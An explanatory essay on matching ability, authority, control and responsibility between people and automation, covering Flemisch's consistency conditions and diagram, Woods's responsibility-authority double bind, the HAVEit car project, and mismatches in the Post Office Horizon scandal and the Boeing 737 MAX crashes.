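# Consistency of ability, authority, control and responsibility in automation design, and whether mismatches can be found before deployment

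## The four concepts and why designers began to compare them

Automation design divides a job between people and machines. An autopilot holds the altitude while the crew talks to air traffic control, and a plant computer regulates a chemical process while an operator watches the screens. Each arrangement reflects decisions about what each party can do (ability), what each may do (authority), what each actually steers (control) and who answers for the result (responsibility).

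In 2012 Frank Flemisch and five co-authors, who worked on highly automated cars, compared the four concepts and argued that they should match, so that nobody is held responsible for something they lack the authority or ability to influence. They called this match consistency. Others have since applied the idea well beyond vehicles. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues made it one of four properties they require of any system in which people and AI work together, and applied it to automated job interviews as well as cars. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies it to AI programs that write and run software. After an incident, companies often blame whichever engineer approved the action or happened to be on call, even if that engineer had no authority to halt the program or no time to step in.

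### Two pilots, four concepts

An airliner with a captain and a co-pilot illustrates all four concepts. At any moment, one pilot flies and the other assists. The captain has seniority and may take over whenever he or she sees fit.

Ability means having the skill, information and resources, such as time, tools and other people, to perceive a situation, choose an adequate action and carry it out. A captain usually has more experience than the co-pilot, but the co-pilot may be better able to handle a given approach if the captain has only just looked up from a chart. A person can therefore lose ability in seconds without losing skill. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a car that alerts its driver to a danger at the last second, when the driver still knows how to steer but no longer has time to do it.

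Authority is what a person or machine may do under the design. Its two forms are control authority, which is permission to carry out the task, and change authority, which is permission to alter who is in control. When the co-pilot flies, the co-pilot has control authority and the captain keeps change authority. The crew transfers control through a fixed spoken exchange in which one pilot announces the takeover and the other confirms it. Designers can separate the two forms for machines as well. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, the automation could normally only propose a different split of the driving. It could change the split by itself only in a few listed situations, such as emergency braking or when a driver had not reacted to escalating alarms.

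Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, define control as actual influence strong enough to move a situation towards a wanted state or keep it there. This normally takes a loop of perceiving, choosing, acting and perceiving the effect. Ability and authority make control possible but do not produce it. A captain who has the right and the skill to land the aircraft, but only gazes out of the side window, is not controlling it. Control can also be shared. With cruise control on, the car manages its speed and the driver steers. Designers often picture such arrangements on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic.

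Assigned responsibility is the duty, given in advance, to see that a task goes well, and it is meant to motivate. Retrospective responsibility arises afterwards, when others call someone to account or look for someone to blame. For example, the pilot who is flying has a duty to fly well, but if an inexperienced co-pilot causes an accident, the captain will usually have to answer for it too. Courts may divide the penalty by percentage, such as 20% to one party and 80% to another, but people rarely use numbers when they assign responsibility in advance. A common division makes the manufacturer responsible for ensuring that the machine behaves as technical standards require, and the operator responsible for using it as the manual describes.

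*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) separates role responsibility, the duties assigned to a person, from causal responsibility, the person's actual influence on the outcome, because neither duty nor blame measures how much someone's actions contributed to what happened. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the two can differ when the design keeps the person from acting or when chance in the machine and its surroundings reduces the effect of their actions.

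### Decisions made outside the cockpit

The two pilots decide little of this on the day. The aircraft maker decided which modes the autopilot has and who can overrule whom. The airline chose the training, rosters and procedures, and regulators wrote the licensing rules. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues include training, oversight procedures and policy in what shapes people's ability and authority to act. A law can settle some of this decades before a design exists. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles, or guide their animals, at all times. According to Flemisch and colleagues, the mention of animals later opened a loophole for forms of control less direct than a steering wheel.

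Retrospective responsibility is also assigned outside the design process, by investigators, employers and courts. What they learn from an accident can inform the next design.

Control varies most from minute to minute because it depends on who is acting, but the design limits how far it can vary, so a check at design time is conceivable. For each task, a team can write down who will have the skill, information and time, who will have permission, and who will answer for the outcome, and then compare the entries before deployment. The comparison relies on the team's assumptions about ability, which fatigue, a degraded sensor or a new habit can later make wrong.

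### An adviser whose answer the user could take or leave

The worry is older than the four-part scheme. In 1985, Woods, writing from Westinghouse's research centre, described in *Cognitive Technologies* a hypothetical expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to problems such as medical diagnosis. Developers were building such systems at the time. The user starts the session and supplies the data the program decides it needs. The program then offers a solution, perhaps with a justification, and the user acts on it or overrides it. Developers judged such a program by whether its solutions were usually correct. The user had to filter out the bad ones and was responsible for the outcome.

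On paper the user had the authority to override. Woods doubted that this authority amounted to much in practice.

A physician working with such a program can accept or reject its answer, but she has had little part in reaching it, because the program controlled the questions. To reject well, she must recognise a wrong answer, and the display may not help. Programs of this type often showed confidence scores that looked like measurements but were actually rankings, so the distance between 0.9 and 0.6 had no definite meaning. Whether she accepts or rejects the answer, she may turn out to be wrong. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) lists the ways this can happen to an advised user. She may reject a right answer, follow a wrong one, or rightly distrust a bad answer and then fail to solve the case on her own.

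Judging case by case is therefore difficult and risky, and two blanket policies seem safer. If the physician most fears being held responsible for the program's mistakes, she can reject all its advice, perhaps after finding or inventing grounds to call it unreliable. She still makes the decisions she is responsible for, but the program is useless. If she most fears having to explain why she overruled a machine that is usually right, she can accept everything it recommends. The program then makes the decisions, but she is still responsible for the results. Woods called this the responsibility-authority double bind.

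A conscientious user might check the program by solving every case independently and comparing answers, but that brings back the work the program was supposed to save. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer aid than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer's.

Woods contrasted the computer consultant with a human specialist. People who refer a problem to a specialist generally hand over both authority and responsibility. The computer consultant made most of the decisions, but its user remained responsible.

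His consultant was hypothetical, though, and there was little evidence to support the example. Woods could point to reports of the double bind among users of simpler decision aids and among operators of automated industrial plant. He also conceded that researchers knew very little about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. He showed that users face a pressure but gave no rate at which they yield to it.

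The 1994 book adds a case with real workers and no intelligent machine. By then Woods and colleagues defined the double bind more broadly, as responsibility for an outcome without the authority to take the actions one sees as necessary. They drew on Hirschhorn's study of a nuclear power plant after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, when the US regulator was encouraging utilities to write detailed work procedures. Managers demanded verbatim compliance, but the procedures had gaps and sometimes contradicted one another. Workers were in the wrong if they departed from a procedure or if they followed one that turned out to be inadequate, and waiting for formal permission to deviate cut output. Licensed staff risked personal fines. Workers coped through what Hirschhorn called a covert work system, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said." If written procedures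 can create the same double bind as an expert system, the cause is the split between authority and responsibility, and computers are just one way of creating it.

### Operators left with the hardest cases

Woods also quotes a complaint about chip-design software. The program lays out the circuit without involving the engineer and leaves five wires unconnected, which the engineer is supposed to fix. The engineer may now change whatever needs changing, but lacks the ability to do it well. Not knowing why the program put anything where it did, the engineer has to rethink the whole problem from the beginning.

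Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had examined this problem two years before Woods's article, mainly for process plants. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These remaining tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the hardest is taking over when something has gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload. But manual skill decays without practice, so a once expert operator may overcorrect and set the process swinging. Unused knowledge also becomes hard to recall, and the operator lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get that feel, but in an emergency there is no time to do so.

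Monitoring automation is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention for at most about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. She also called monitoring an impossible task when the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for certain decisions, since the operator then has no sound basis for judging which of the computer's decisions to accept. The resulting job is boring but carries great responsibility, and it gives the operator no chance to gain or keep the skills needed to meet that responsibility. At one plant she knew of, night-shift operators turned the automation off and ran the process by hand unless managers stayed to watch.

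Experiments support the vigilance limit, but much of the rest of Bainbridge's argument is reasoning, backed by some studies and an anecdote or two. She also allowed for exceptions. Frequent alarms keep operators in practice, and a process that can shut itself down simply and cheaply doesn't need an operator to step in. The problem is therefore worst in highly reliable systems that can't easily be shut down, and she concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on operator training.

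Woods described a user with too little authority for the responsibility, and Bainbridge an operator with too little ability. By 1991 the aviation industry wanted a general rule. The US airlines' trade association had complained that there was no scientifically based philosophy for deciding which tasks belong to the machine and which to the pilot. Billings (1991) proposed one in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, written for NASA. US airlines had by then flown highly automated two-pilot aircraft for ten years, and accident rates had held steady or declined, but Billings found a new class of mishap in which crew and automation interacted badly. He based his philosophy on a premise that Woods and colleagues later quoted with approval: people who are to remain responsible for safe operation must retain effective authority.

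### The same words with other meanings

Researchers who compare authority with responsibility do not all define the terms the same way. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, credit Woods with first identifying such mismatches. They define authority as the requirement to execute a task, whereas in the 2012 account it is a permission. They define responsibility as accountability for the task's outcome in an organisational, regulatory and legal sense.

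The difference in definitions affects which arrangements count as mismatches. Suppose the co-pilot flies and the captain is accountable for the flight. Ijtsma and colleagues would call this a mismatch, because one person executes the task and another is accountable for it, so the captain must monitor the co-pilot. If authority means permission, the captain has authority because he or she may take over at any moment, and the arrangement is sound as long as the captain is also able to do so. The 2015 definition suits a simulation of who has to monitor whom, but it does not by itself identify unfair or unsafe arrangements.

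Other terms also vary between sources. In their 2024 chapter, Flemisch and colleagues add autonomy to the list, arguing that an agent that others push around too strongly cannot be in control. They also separate accountability from responsibility, which they treat partly as a feeling that motivates a person to seek control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists authority, access, tooling and time as separate requirements. The last three would mostly fall under ability in the older scheme.

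### Why a machine's share falls on people

Machines can have ability, authority and control in all of these accounts. But Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues stated in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013) that only people bear responsibility for consequences and decide how much authority to delegate to a machine. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also reserve responsibility for people, and want designers to trace whatever a machine is able and allowed to do back to engineers, operators, users or managers.

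Part of the reason is that an assigned duty works by motivating someone who knows about it, and philosophers commonly make such awareness a condition of moral responsibility. Accountability also requires someone to answer to. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) adopts the scholar Bovens's view that an accountable actor has to explain its conduct to a forum, which then evaluates it. Courts, regulators and employers have long served as forums for people and organisations. Horse riding is an older parallel. A horse is stronger and faster than its rider and may react to a danger before the rider notices it, yet the rider keeps most of the responsibility, even on a loose rein. The breeder or owner is responsible only if the horse behaves outside the accepted range.

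A designer who assigns the machine's share of responsibility to its makers, rather than to the operator, still has to check whether the makers have the ability, authority and control to match. A system that learns after delivery may act in ways its programmers could not predict, and writers on the subject call it a responsibility gap when nobody can properly answer for what the system did. Many people and several companies may also have contributed to one decision without any of them having much control over the whole.

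## What consistency requires

In 2012 Flemisch's group defined consistency through four conditions. Two are inequalities that every person and machine in a system has to satisfy:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

An actor should have authority over no more of the work than it can handle, and should be assigned responsibility in advance for no more than it has authority over. While the system runs, whichever partner exercises control needs enough ability and authority to do so. The partner that had more control must also carry more responsibility. If that partner is a machine, its share goes to the people behind it.

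This comparison is needed to identify a case that the inequalities allow. Suppose a car drives itself for a whole journey while its driver sits alert and free to take over at any time. Because the driver is able and permitted to drive, the inequalities allow the designers to make the driver responsible for everything, even though the car did all the driving. Flemisch's group described this arrangement, in which one side has all the control and the other has all the responsibility, as the extreme form of inconsistency.

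The four conditions are harder to apply to a cockpit. While the co-pilot flies, the captain has less control and so should apparently have less responsibility, yet captains are usually held responsible for their co-pilots' accidents. A designer could count the captain's right to take over as a form of control, or treat command as a separate task with its own responsibility, and the conditions don't determine which.

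The inequalities also set only upper limits. A design in which nobody is responsible for checking the brakes satisfies both, so a team has to check separately whether every task has someone responsible for it.

### Fairness and safety

The group briefly argued that responsibility without enough authority and ability would be unfair, and that it would be unwise to give authority to an actor who lacks the ability to use it. The unfairness wrongs the person who takes the blame, but misplaced authority affects more people because it endangers everyone nearby.

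Fairness and safety do not always go together. If a captain lets a co-pilot attempt a landing beyond the co-pilot's skill and promises to take all the blame, the co-pilot is not treated unfairly, but the passengers are still in danger. If a court fines a driver for a crash that no driver could have prevented, the fine is unjust, but it did not make that crash more likely because it came afterward.

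Safety is another reason to match responsibility to authority. In 1994, Woods and colleagues reported what they called limited but consistent evidence that splitting the two appeared to make organisations worse at handling surprises that their routines did not cover. They also drew on studies of nuclear plant operators using paper instructions in simulated and real accidents. Some operators kept following the steps after the situation had changed, while others saw that the steps no longer fitted but adapted them badly. Punishing both mistakes puts operators in the double bind just when safety most depends on their judgement.

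The rule that responsibility should follow control likewise has two justifications. It is fair to the partner who did little, and it may influence how the other partner behaves. Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) argue in *Taming artificial intelligence* that control enables people to achieve good outcomes with AI and accountability motivates them to do so. By that reasoning, a manufacturer whose software does most of the driving has less reason to be careful if it bears no responsibility for that driving.

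Flemisch's group also noticed pressures in the opposite direction. People who rate their own abilities highly tend to want authority to match. Having both the ability and the authority to act can also create a responsibility, as when a bystander could have helped someone in danger and did not. If designers treated these tendencies as strict rules, ability, authority and responsibility would all have to be equal. That would rule out useful reserves that the inequalities allow, such as a co-pilot who could land the aircraft but has no part in the current landing.

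### The diagram

The group devised the ability-authority-control-responsibility diagram to show all four concepts together. Its base is a horizontal scale running from fully manual to fully automatic. Each point on the scale represents a split of control between the human and the machine, with the two shares adding up to 100%. Marks for the human go above the scale and marks for the machine go below it.

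| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Long bars | The splits of control that each partner has the ability to handle in this situation |
| Short bars | The splits that the design permits, one for each mode. A solid border marks the active mode and a dashed border the modes in reserve |
| Arrows | Change authority. A solid arrow means that the partner may switch modes, and a dashed arrow that it may only propose a switch |
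| Vertical lines | The control that each partner actually exercises |
| C | The control token, which marks the split that is supposed to apply, such as the mode on the dashboard display |
| R | The division of responsibility between the human and the people behind the machine |

In the diagram, the short bars should lie within the long ones, because a mode outside the long bars would give a partner authority beyond its ability. In one of the group's illustrations, the machine needs the human to supply at least 20% of the control, so no mode should give the human less. In another, the surroundings are so difficult that the human also needs a lot of help, and the only workable splits have the human supplying 20% to 40% of the control and the machine the rest.

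The vertical lines should meet, meaning the two partners' actual control adds up to the whole. The diagram marks the token separately because the intended split and the actual one can differ. For example, a driver may press a button and assume the car has taken over when the automation cannot accept control.

R, the mark for responsibility, is the least exact, but the group thought designers should discuss even a vague division of responsibility. Placing R on the same scale as control makes one kind of mismatch easy to see. If the machine does 80% of the driving and R is at the human end, the people who made the machine have too little responsibility.

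The design team draws the diagram from its estimates of what each partner can do. If the team overestimates how quickly drivers react, the long bar will be too long and the diagram will look consistent. Each diagram also covers a single situation, so a design needs a set of them, and the team has to think of the situations. The group demonstrated the diagram on cars it was already working on, but did not test whether teams find more mismatches with it than without it.

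### One car in three situations

Those cars came from HAVEit, which ran from January 2008 to July 2011. *The HAVEit project* (Schieben, 2012) reports that a group of 17 companies and research institutes, led by the supplier Continental, built seven vehicles on a budget of 28 million euros. The driver could choose among three modes. In the assisted mode, the driver did most of the driving. In the semi-automated mode, adaptive cruise control managed the speed and the distance to the car ahead while the driver steered. In the highly automated mode, the car also steered, although the driver was supposed to stay involved.

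In normal driving, both long bars cover the entire scale because the driver and the automation can each handle any split. The three modes appear as short bars well inside the long ones. The driver may switch between modes, while the automation may only suggest a switch. Neither partner has authority beyond its ability.

Then the sensors degrade, or the surroundings become too difficult for them. The automation's long bar shrinks and no longer reaches the highly automated mode. The car withdraws that mode and stops highlighting it on the display, so the driver can choose only between the other two. Authority has shrunk with ability, as the principle requires, but this works only if the car detects that its ability has fallen.

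In the emergency, a hazard appears too suddenly for the driver to react in time, and the driver's bar in the diagram shrinks. The automation gains the authority to control the car completely and to switch modes without asking. It moves the token to an emergency setting and takes over. The driver can still override it, even though the diagram shows that the driver is no longer able to handle the situation.

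The designers knew this was inconsistent. They accepted it because liability and traffic law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the automation's interventions.

Removing the override would not necessarily have fixed the problem. If the law still held the driver responsible during those seconds, the driver would have had responsibility without authority. When someone is responsible for a task they cannot perform, no choice of authority satisfies both inequalities. Removing the mismatch would have required either legislators to move the responsibility elsewhere or a change that restored the driver's ability, such as sensors that detect hazards earlier.

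There is also a non-legal argument for the override, which is that the car may wrongly detect an emergency or wrongly classify the driver as unable to cope. A driver who can see that the road is clear has good reason to cancel a sudden stop, but a startled driver might cancel a stop that was needed. Which danger is greater depends on how often each error occurs, and that cannot be determined from the inequalities. The exception therefore lets designers trade consistency against other aims rather than treat it as an absolute rule, provided that they record the mismatch and their reason for accepting it.

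*Towards Highly Automated Driving* (Flemisch, Nashashibi and colleagues, 2010) describes a car that estimated drowsiness and distraction from a camera trained on the driver's eyes and from steering and lane keeping, because drowsy drivers wander more within their lane. When it detected either state, it could start moving control back to the driver. That seems to give more work to the partner whose ability has just dropped. The designers chose this because the driver was still responsible and had to be fit to drive. It satisfies the inequalities only if the request to take over wakes the driver up, so the car also needed a fallback for drivers who did not respond.

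### Why percentages are not enough

Flemisch's group usually worded the inequalities in terms of portions, saying that the portion of control for which someone is responsible should not exceed the portion for which they have authority and ability. The diagram's scale also encourages readers to compare portions by size, but two portions can be the same size and cover different work.

In a hypothetical car, steering makes up 40% of the driving, braking 30% and keeping a lookout 30%. The designers authorise the driver to steer and make the driver responsible for braking. The driver then has authority over 40% of the work and responsibility for 30%, which satisfies the inequality, even though only the automation is authorised to brake.

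Comparing lists of tasks exposes the error, because braking is not on a list that contains only steering. Every task on a person's responsibility list should also be on that person's authority list, and every task on the authority list should also be on the ability list. The 2012 account also includes this version, stating that actors should have authority or responsibility only for tasks that they or their resources can perform. This wording about tasks is stricter than the other one.

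Percentages do have a definite meaning in some systems. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, separate sharing by task, as when cruise control manages the speed and the driver steers, from sharing in which both partners act on the same control at once. A common formula for the latter is

u = λu_h + (1 − λ)u_c

where u_h is the driver's input, u_c the automation's input and u the command that reaches the vehicle. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the driver has full authority over the steering, and at 0 the automation does. The weight can stay fixed or change with the driver's state.

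Even here, a partner with a share of the authority may not control the outcome. Suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead and the weight is 0.5. The driver steers 10 degrees to the left and the automation 10 degrees to the right. Either manoeuvre would have avoided the obstacle, but the formula averages them to zero and the car drives into it. Each partner had the ability to avoid the obstacle and half of the authority, but neither controlled the outcome. Wang and colleagues note that the inputs combine without conflict when the partners' target paths are similar, and that the problem becomes hard when they are not. They list ways of measuring such conflicts from the forces on the steering wheel, such as how often the partners push in opposite directions.

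Averages over time hide mismatches in the same way. A driver who pays attention for 57 minutes of an hour can take control 95% of the time, but the car may need help during the other three minutes. A proper check therefore covers each task in each situation the design allows, including the few seconds when control passes between driver and car. HAVEit's designers did something like this when they drew separate diagrams for normal driving, degraded sensors and an emergency.

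Another difficulty is that Flemisch's group defined a person's ability to include their resources and what those resources can do. This makes sense for a captain with a competent crew, but in a car it would allow a designer to call an inattentive driver able to steer because the automation can steer. The driver would lose that ability when the automation fails, just when they need it. A careful team would list separately what the driver can do without the automation, at least for every task the driver must take over when it fails.

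### When each partner misjudges who is in control

Even a well-matched design depends on the human and the machine having the same model of who is doing what. A driver builds this model from the manual, the display and experience. The car's model may be just a software variable that records who is in control, and it is based largely on programmers' assumptions about drivers.

If the driver believes the car is steering but the software registers the driver as steering, nobody steers. Flemisch's group called this a control deficit, and it can end in a crash. In a control surplus, the driver and the car both act as if they were in control, so they may work against each other. The group considered a surplus fairly easy to handle in highly automated driving, because it mostly annoys drivers and the car can respond by giving them more control.

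Neither of these violates the inequalities. Both partners may have the ability and authority to steer, and matching responsibility, while the car drifts out of its lane. This breaks the condition that someone suitable must actually be exercising control, and it can happen within a second.

To prevent deficits, HAVEit used what its designers called interlocked transitions, which Schieben compares to a handshake. The partner giving up control keeps it until there are clear signs that the other has taken it, as in the pilots' spoken exchange. When the automation approached a limit, it warned the driver with sounds and a message on the display. It gave up control only after detecting either hands on the wheel together with force on the wheel or a pedal, or the press of a button that selected a lower level of automation. If the driver did not respond in time, the car brought itself to a safe stop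 and stayed there until the driver took over.

The project tested handovers in driving simulators. Flemisch and colleagues reported a first experiment in 2010 with 16 people on a 50-minute motorway course. Eight drove manually, and eight used the highly automated mode and had to take over when conditions exceeded what the system could manage. Those eight had no serious trouble when the car requested a takeover, and they reacted especially fast when they knew the system's limits and could predict them. But they reacted later than the manual drivers to sudden events that the system had not detected. No takeover itself caused a critical situation. Some participants complained that the automation was of limited use if they still had to pay attention.

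That delay shows the limit of interlocking, because the handshake begins only when the automation recognises that it needs help. If the automation misses a hazard, it sends no request, and there is a deficit even though the software and the driver agree about who is in control. The experiment also had only eight people in each group, which is too few to show much about rare failures.

Schieben and Temme's *Intermediate results of the Human Factors work in the EU-Project HAVEit* reports another simulator study, in which all participants recognised when the car refused a change of mode and handled it safely. The study also found some problems with a takeover design that was too conservative. A handshake can thus require too little proof, since hands resting on a wheel do not show that the driver has understood the traffic. If it requires too much, the car may still be in control when the driver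 wants to steer.

Offering fewer modes also reduces the chances of confusion. In *Beyond Levels of Automation*, Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues (2024) point out that users can tell only a limited number of modes apart and usually know far less about the technology than its engineers do. They advise against building every technically possible level of automation. In their restatement, consistency between capability, authority, control and responsibility depends on everyone involved, including designers, first having sufficiently consistent mental models.

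### The version for meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from debates about autonomous weapons. It refers to the idea that people should remain in control of such systems and therefore morally responsible for what they do. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this idea into two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people concerned. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both how it works and what is morally at stake.

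An engineer cannot work out what to build from either condition alone, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues wrote their four properties to help with that. Under their consistency property, people should be responsible only for tasks they have the authority to perform, and have authority only over tasks they are able to perform. The purpose is not only to divide up the driving but also to ensure that people can bring the system back when it strays outside the limits of what it morally ought to do. Its designers should have written those limits down.

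Only humans carry responsibility in this version, so an AI system only has to pass the comparison of authority with ability. The people who take on its share of responsibility have to pass the full check, and some may fail it. Grote and colleagues observe that when systems keep adapting, even the experts who created them have less control over them.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also argue that having the final say is not enough. In their hiring example, an AI system scores recorded video interviews, and the employer sets the pass mark and decides whom to hire. The employer has all the formal authority, but a manager who approves the system's recommendations without assessing any candidates can make little use of it, like a driver who has lost track of the traffic. According to *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, a company that expects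 an employee to review an AI system's output must provide time, criteria, access to the evidence, training and the authority to reject or correct the output. Without these, the reviewer is "formally responsible but practically powerless."

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues first state that authority should not exceed ability, but then introduce their practical advice by saying that authority should not be smaller than ability. This reversal looks like a slip. A team that followed it literally would have to extend an AI system's authority every time the system acquired a new skill, which the original rule permits but does not require.

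Another of the four properties adds two requirements that consistency omits. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should be aware of that responsibility at the time, and investigators should be able to trace any outcome to the human decisions behind it. This requires records of decisions about design, use and policy. The paper suggests methods for each property, but its hiring and driving examples are written scenarios, so they show how a team might reason without testing whether it would catch real mismatches.

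### Organisations, societies and earlier decisions

Checking each moment separately can also be too narrow. In their 2024 chapter, Flemisch and colleagues discuss a drunk driver who causes an accident. At the moment of the crash, the driver was too drunk to see properly or steer, and so under the inequalities should not have been responsible for steering. Most people still blame the driver because the driver chose to drink knowing that a drive lay ahead. The relevant ability is the driver's earlier ability to avoid getting drunk.

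The same reasoning applies to organisations. A company that puts an untrained operator on a night shift may be unable to influence the plant during an emergency at three in the morning, but it had plenty of influence when it drew up the roster. Anyone who examines only the control room during the emergency will overlook the company's part in it.

Designers can use the chapter's bow-tie model to include such earlier decisions. Its shape comes from a diagram that the chemical industry uses to analyse hazards. The critical situation is at the knot in the middle, with everything that led up to it fanning out to the left and the consequences and the responses to them fanning out to the right. The chapter surrounds the person and the machine with increasingly large layers: the network of systems they belong to, organisations, societies and the planet. A designer can enlarge the layer that matters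 most for a given problem but should keep the others in view.

This allows a distinction between direct and indirect control. A driver who is ready to react controls the car directly. Direct control can also reach across several layers, as when a president follows a military mission live from the White House and can call it off. Rules of engagement are an example of indirect control. Governments and armed forces write them in advance, then train soldiers in them or build them into machines, and a court may later judge how someone applied them. Indirect control weakens as time passes and as systems become more complex, because the people who wrote the rules cannot foresee everything. The chapter argues that beyond some point most of those affected would no longer call it control, but it gives no way of finding that point.

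Consistency therefore requires the comparison to list lawmakers, managers and engineers separately, with the tasks each can actually perform. A regulator can refuse to approve a car, though it cannot brake one, and a manager who cannot check every decision by a hiring system can still decide how many cases each reviewer gets. Each group should be responsible for the tasks it can perform and no others.

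According to the chapter, people need autonomy as well as ability and authority to have meaningful control and be accountable for it. A reviewer may have the skill and the formal right to reject an AI system's recommendation but still lack autonomy if a supervisor reverses every rejection. Control is also meaningful only in relation to particular people. One group may find that a system responds well to the group's reasons while another finds the same system's behaviour unacceptable, so a team has to specify whose control it is checking.

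Flemisch and colleagues describe the model as a rough mind map of causes and write that it has to be proven in use. It contains no measurements and no rule for dividing responsibility among the layers. A team can use it as a reminder to list the roster, the training budget and the traffic law as possible causes, but the team still has to establish, for each task, whether the people who set them could have acted differently.

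## Kinds of mismatch and the accidents they contributed to

A design can break the consistency conditions in five ways. Three of them break the chain ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility by giving someone responsibility without authority, authority without ability, or responsibility without ability. As HAVEit's emergency override showed, responsibility without ability always comes with one of the other two. It is still listed separately because giving the person more authority would not help.

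Control without responsibility breaks the condition that the partner with more control should carry more of the responsibility. Unclear or competing authority is harder to spot, because each party may satisfy the inequalities when a team checks the parties separately. The team can find the problem only by comparing the parties' authority lists and seeing the same task on two of them.

| Mismatch | What the task lists show | How it leads to harm |
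|---|---|---|
| Responsibility without authority | A task is on someone's responsibility list but not on their authority list | The person sees a problem and cannot correct it, or breaks a rule to do so |
| Authority without ability | A task is on a party's authority list but not on its ability list | The party acts wrongly with full force, and others have to undo the effect |
| Responsibility without ability | A task is on someone's responsibility list but not on their ability list | Everyone else relies on a safeguard that will fail when they need it |
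| Unclear or competing authority | A task is on two authority lists, with no rule about who prevails | The parties work against each other, or each leaves the task to the other |
| Control without responsibility | One party steers the outcome and another answers for it | The party that could improve the design has little reason to |

Most accidents involve more than one of these mismatches, along with unrelated causes such as ice in a sensor or a clogged filter.

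### Responsibility without authority

The British Post Office began introducing its Horizon accounting software into branches in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office held them liable when a branch had less cash than Horizon showed. The sub-postmasters could not investigate whether the software had caused the shortfall. Those who doubted the figure could pay the difference themselves or sign accounts they believed to be wrong, and signing exposed them to a charge of false accounting. By the time the High Court ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, criminal courts had convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters.

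The software alone would not have done this; the Post Office also insisted for years that Horizon was reliable and brought many of the prosecutions itself. But the contract that made sub-postmasters liable for losses and the technical description of what a branch user could see and do both existed from the start. Anyone comparing them could have asked how a sub-postmaster was supposed to challenge a figure from a part of the system they could not access.

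### Authority without ability

The Boeing 737 MAX carried software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one. An activation could last 10 seconds, and another could follow 5 seconds later for as long as the reading stayed high. MCAS therefore had the authority to move the stabiliser repeatedly, but not the ability to distinguish a steep angle from a faulty sensor.

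On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. According to the Indonesian transport safety committee's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the trouble followed the installation of a faulty sensor. That sensor was the only source of data for MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. The aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, but that crew logged them incompletely and nobody repaired the fault. Boeing had not described MCAS by name in the pilots' manuals or training, so the crew of flight 610 had to work out during the flight what was pushing the nose down.

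On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed too, which brought the deaths to 346. This time there was a recommended procedure, which was to cut the electrical power that moves the stabiliser and turn the stabiliser back with a hand wheel. But MCAS had already put the aircraft into a dive, and at that speed the air pressed on the tail too hard for the pilots to turn the wheel. Their remaining option was to switch the power back on, which reactivated MCAS.

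Boeing had relied on pilots to catch a wrong activation of MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, examined this reliance in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It found that Boeing's safety assessments assumed "immediate and appropriate pilot corrective actions" whenever a system such as MCAS moved the controls on its own (Shepardson, 2019). The board's chairman said in the NTSB announcement that the crews had instead faced multiple alarms and alerts at once and had not reacted as Boeing and the regulator assumed they would. MCAS therefore had more authority than its ability justified, and pilots were responsible for correcting it in conditions that exceeded their own ability.

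The functional hazard assessment could have revealed both mismatches. Engineers use this document to list the ways a function can fail and to rate how dangerous each failure would be. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the board as saying that the assessment included the assumptions about pilots. A reviewer who compared it with the pilots' manual would have found that the assessment included a task for the pilots but the manual didn't mention the function.

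Boeing's assumption did have some basis. A stabiliser that moves when it should not is a known emergency, and pilots had a checklist for it whatever the cause. The crew of the previous Lion Air flight used that checklist and landed. A reviewer who asked only whether pilots could counter a runaway stabiliser would have been right to answer yes, but the reviewer also needed to ask whether they could do it while a false stall warning shook the control column, other alerts sounded, and air traffic control kept calling.

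In 2015 a Boeing employee who represented the regulator asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS taking input from only one sensor.

Other causes also contributed. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators named nine contributing factors. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives gives only two in full: the gaps in the maintenance log, and the crew's difficulty in managing the alerts, repeated activations and radio calls. The investigators attributed that difficulty partly to the situation and partly to weaknesses in flying and communication already seen in training. The NTSB did not judge the pilots.

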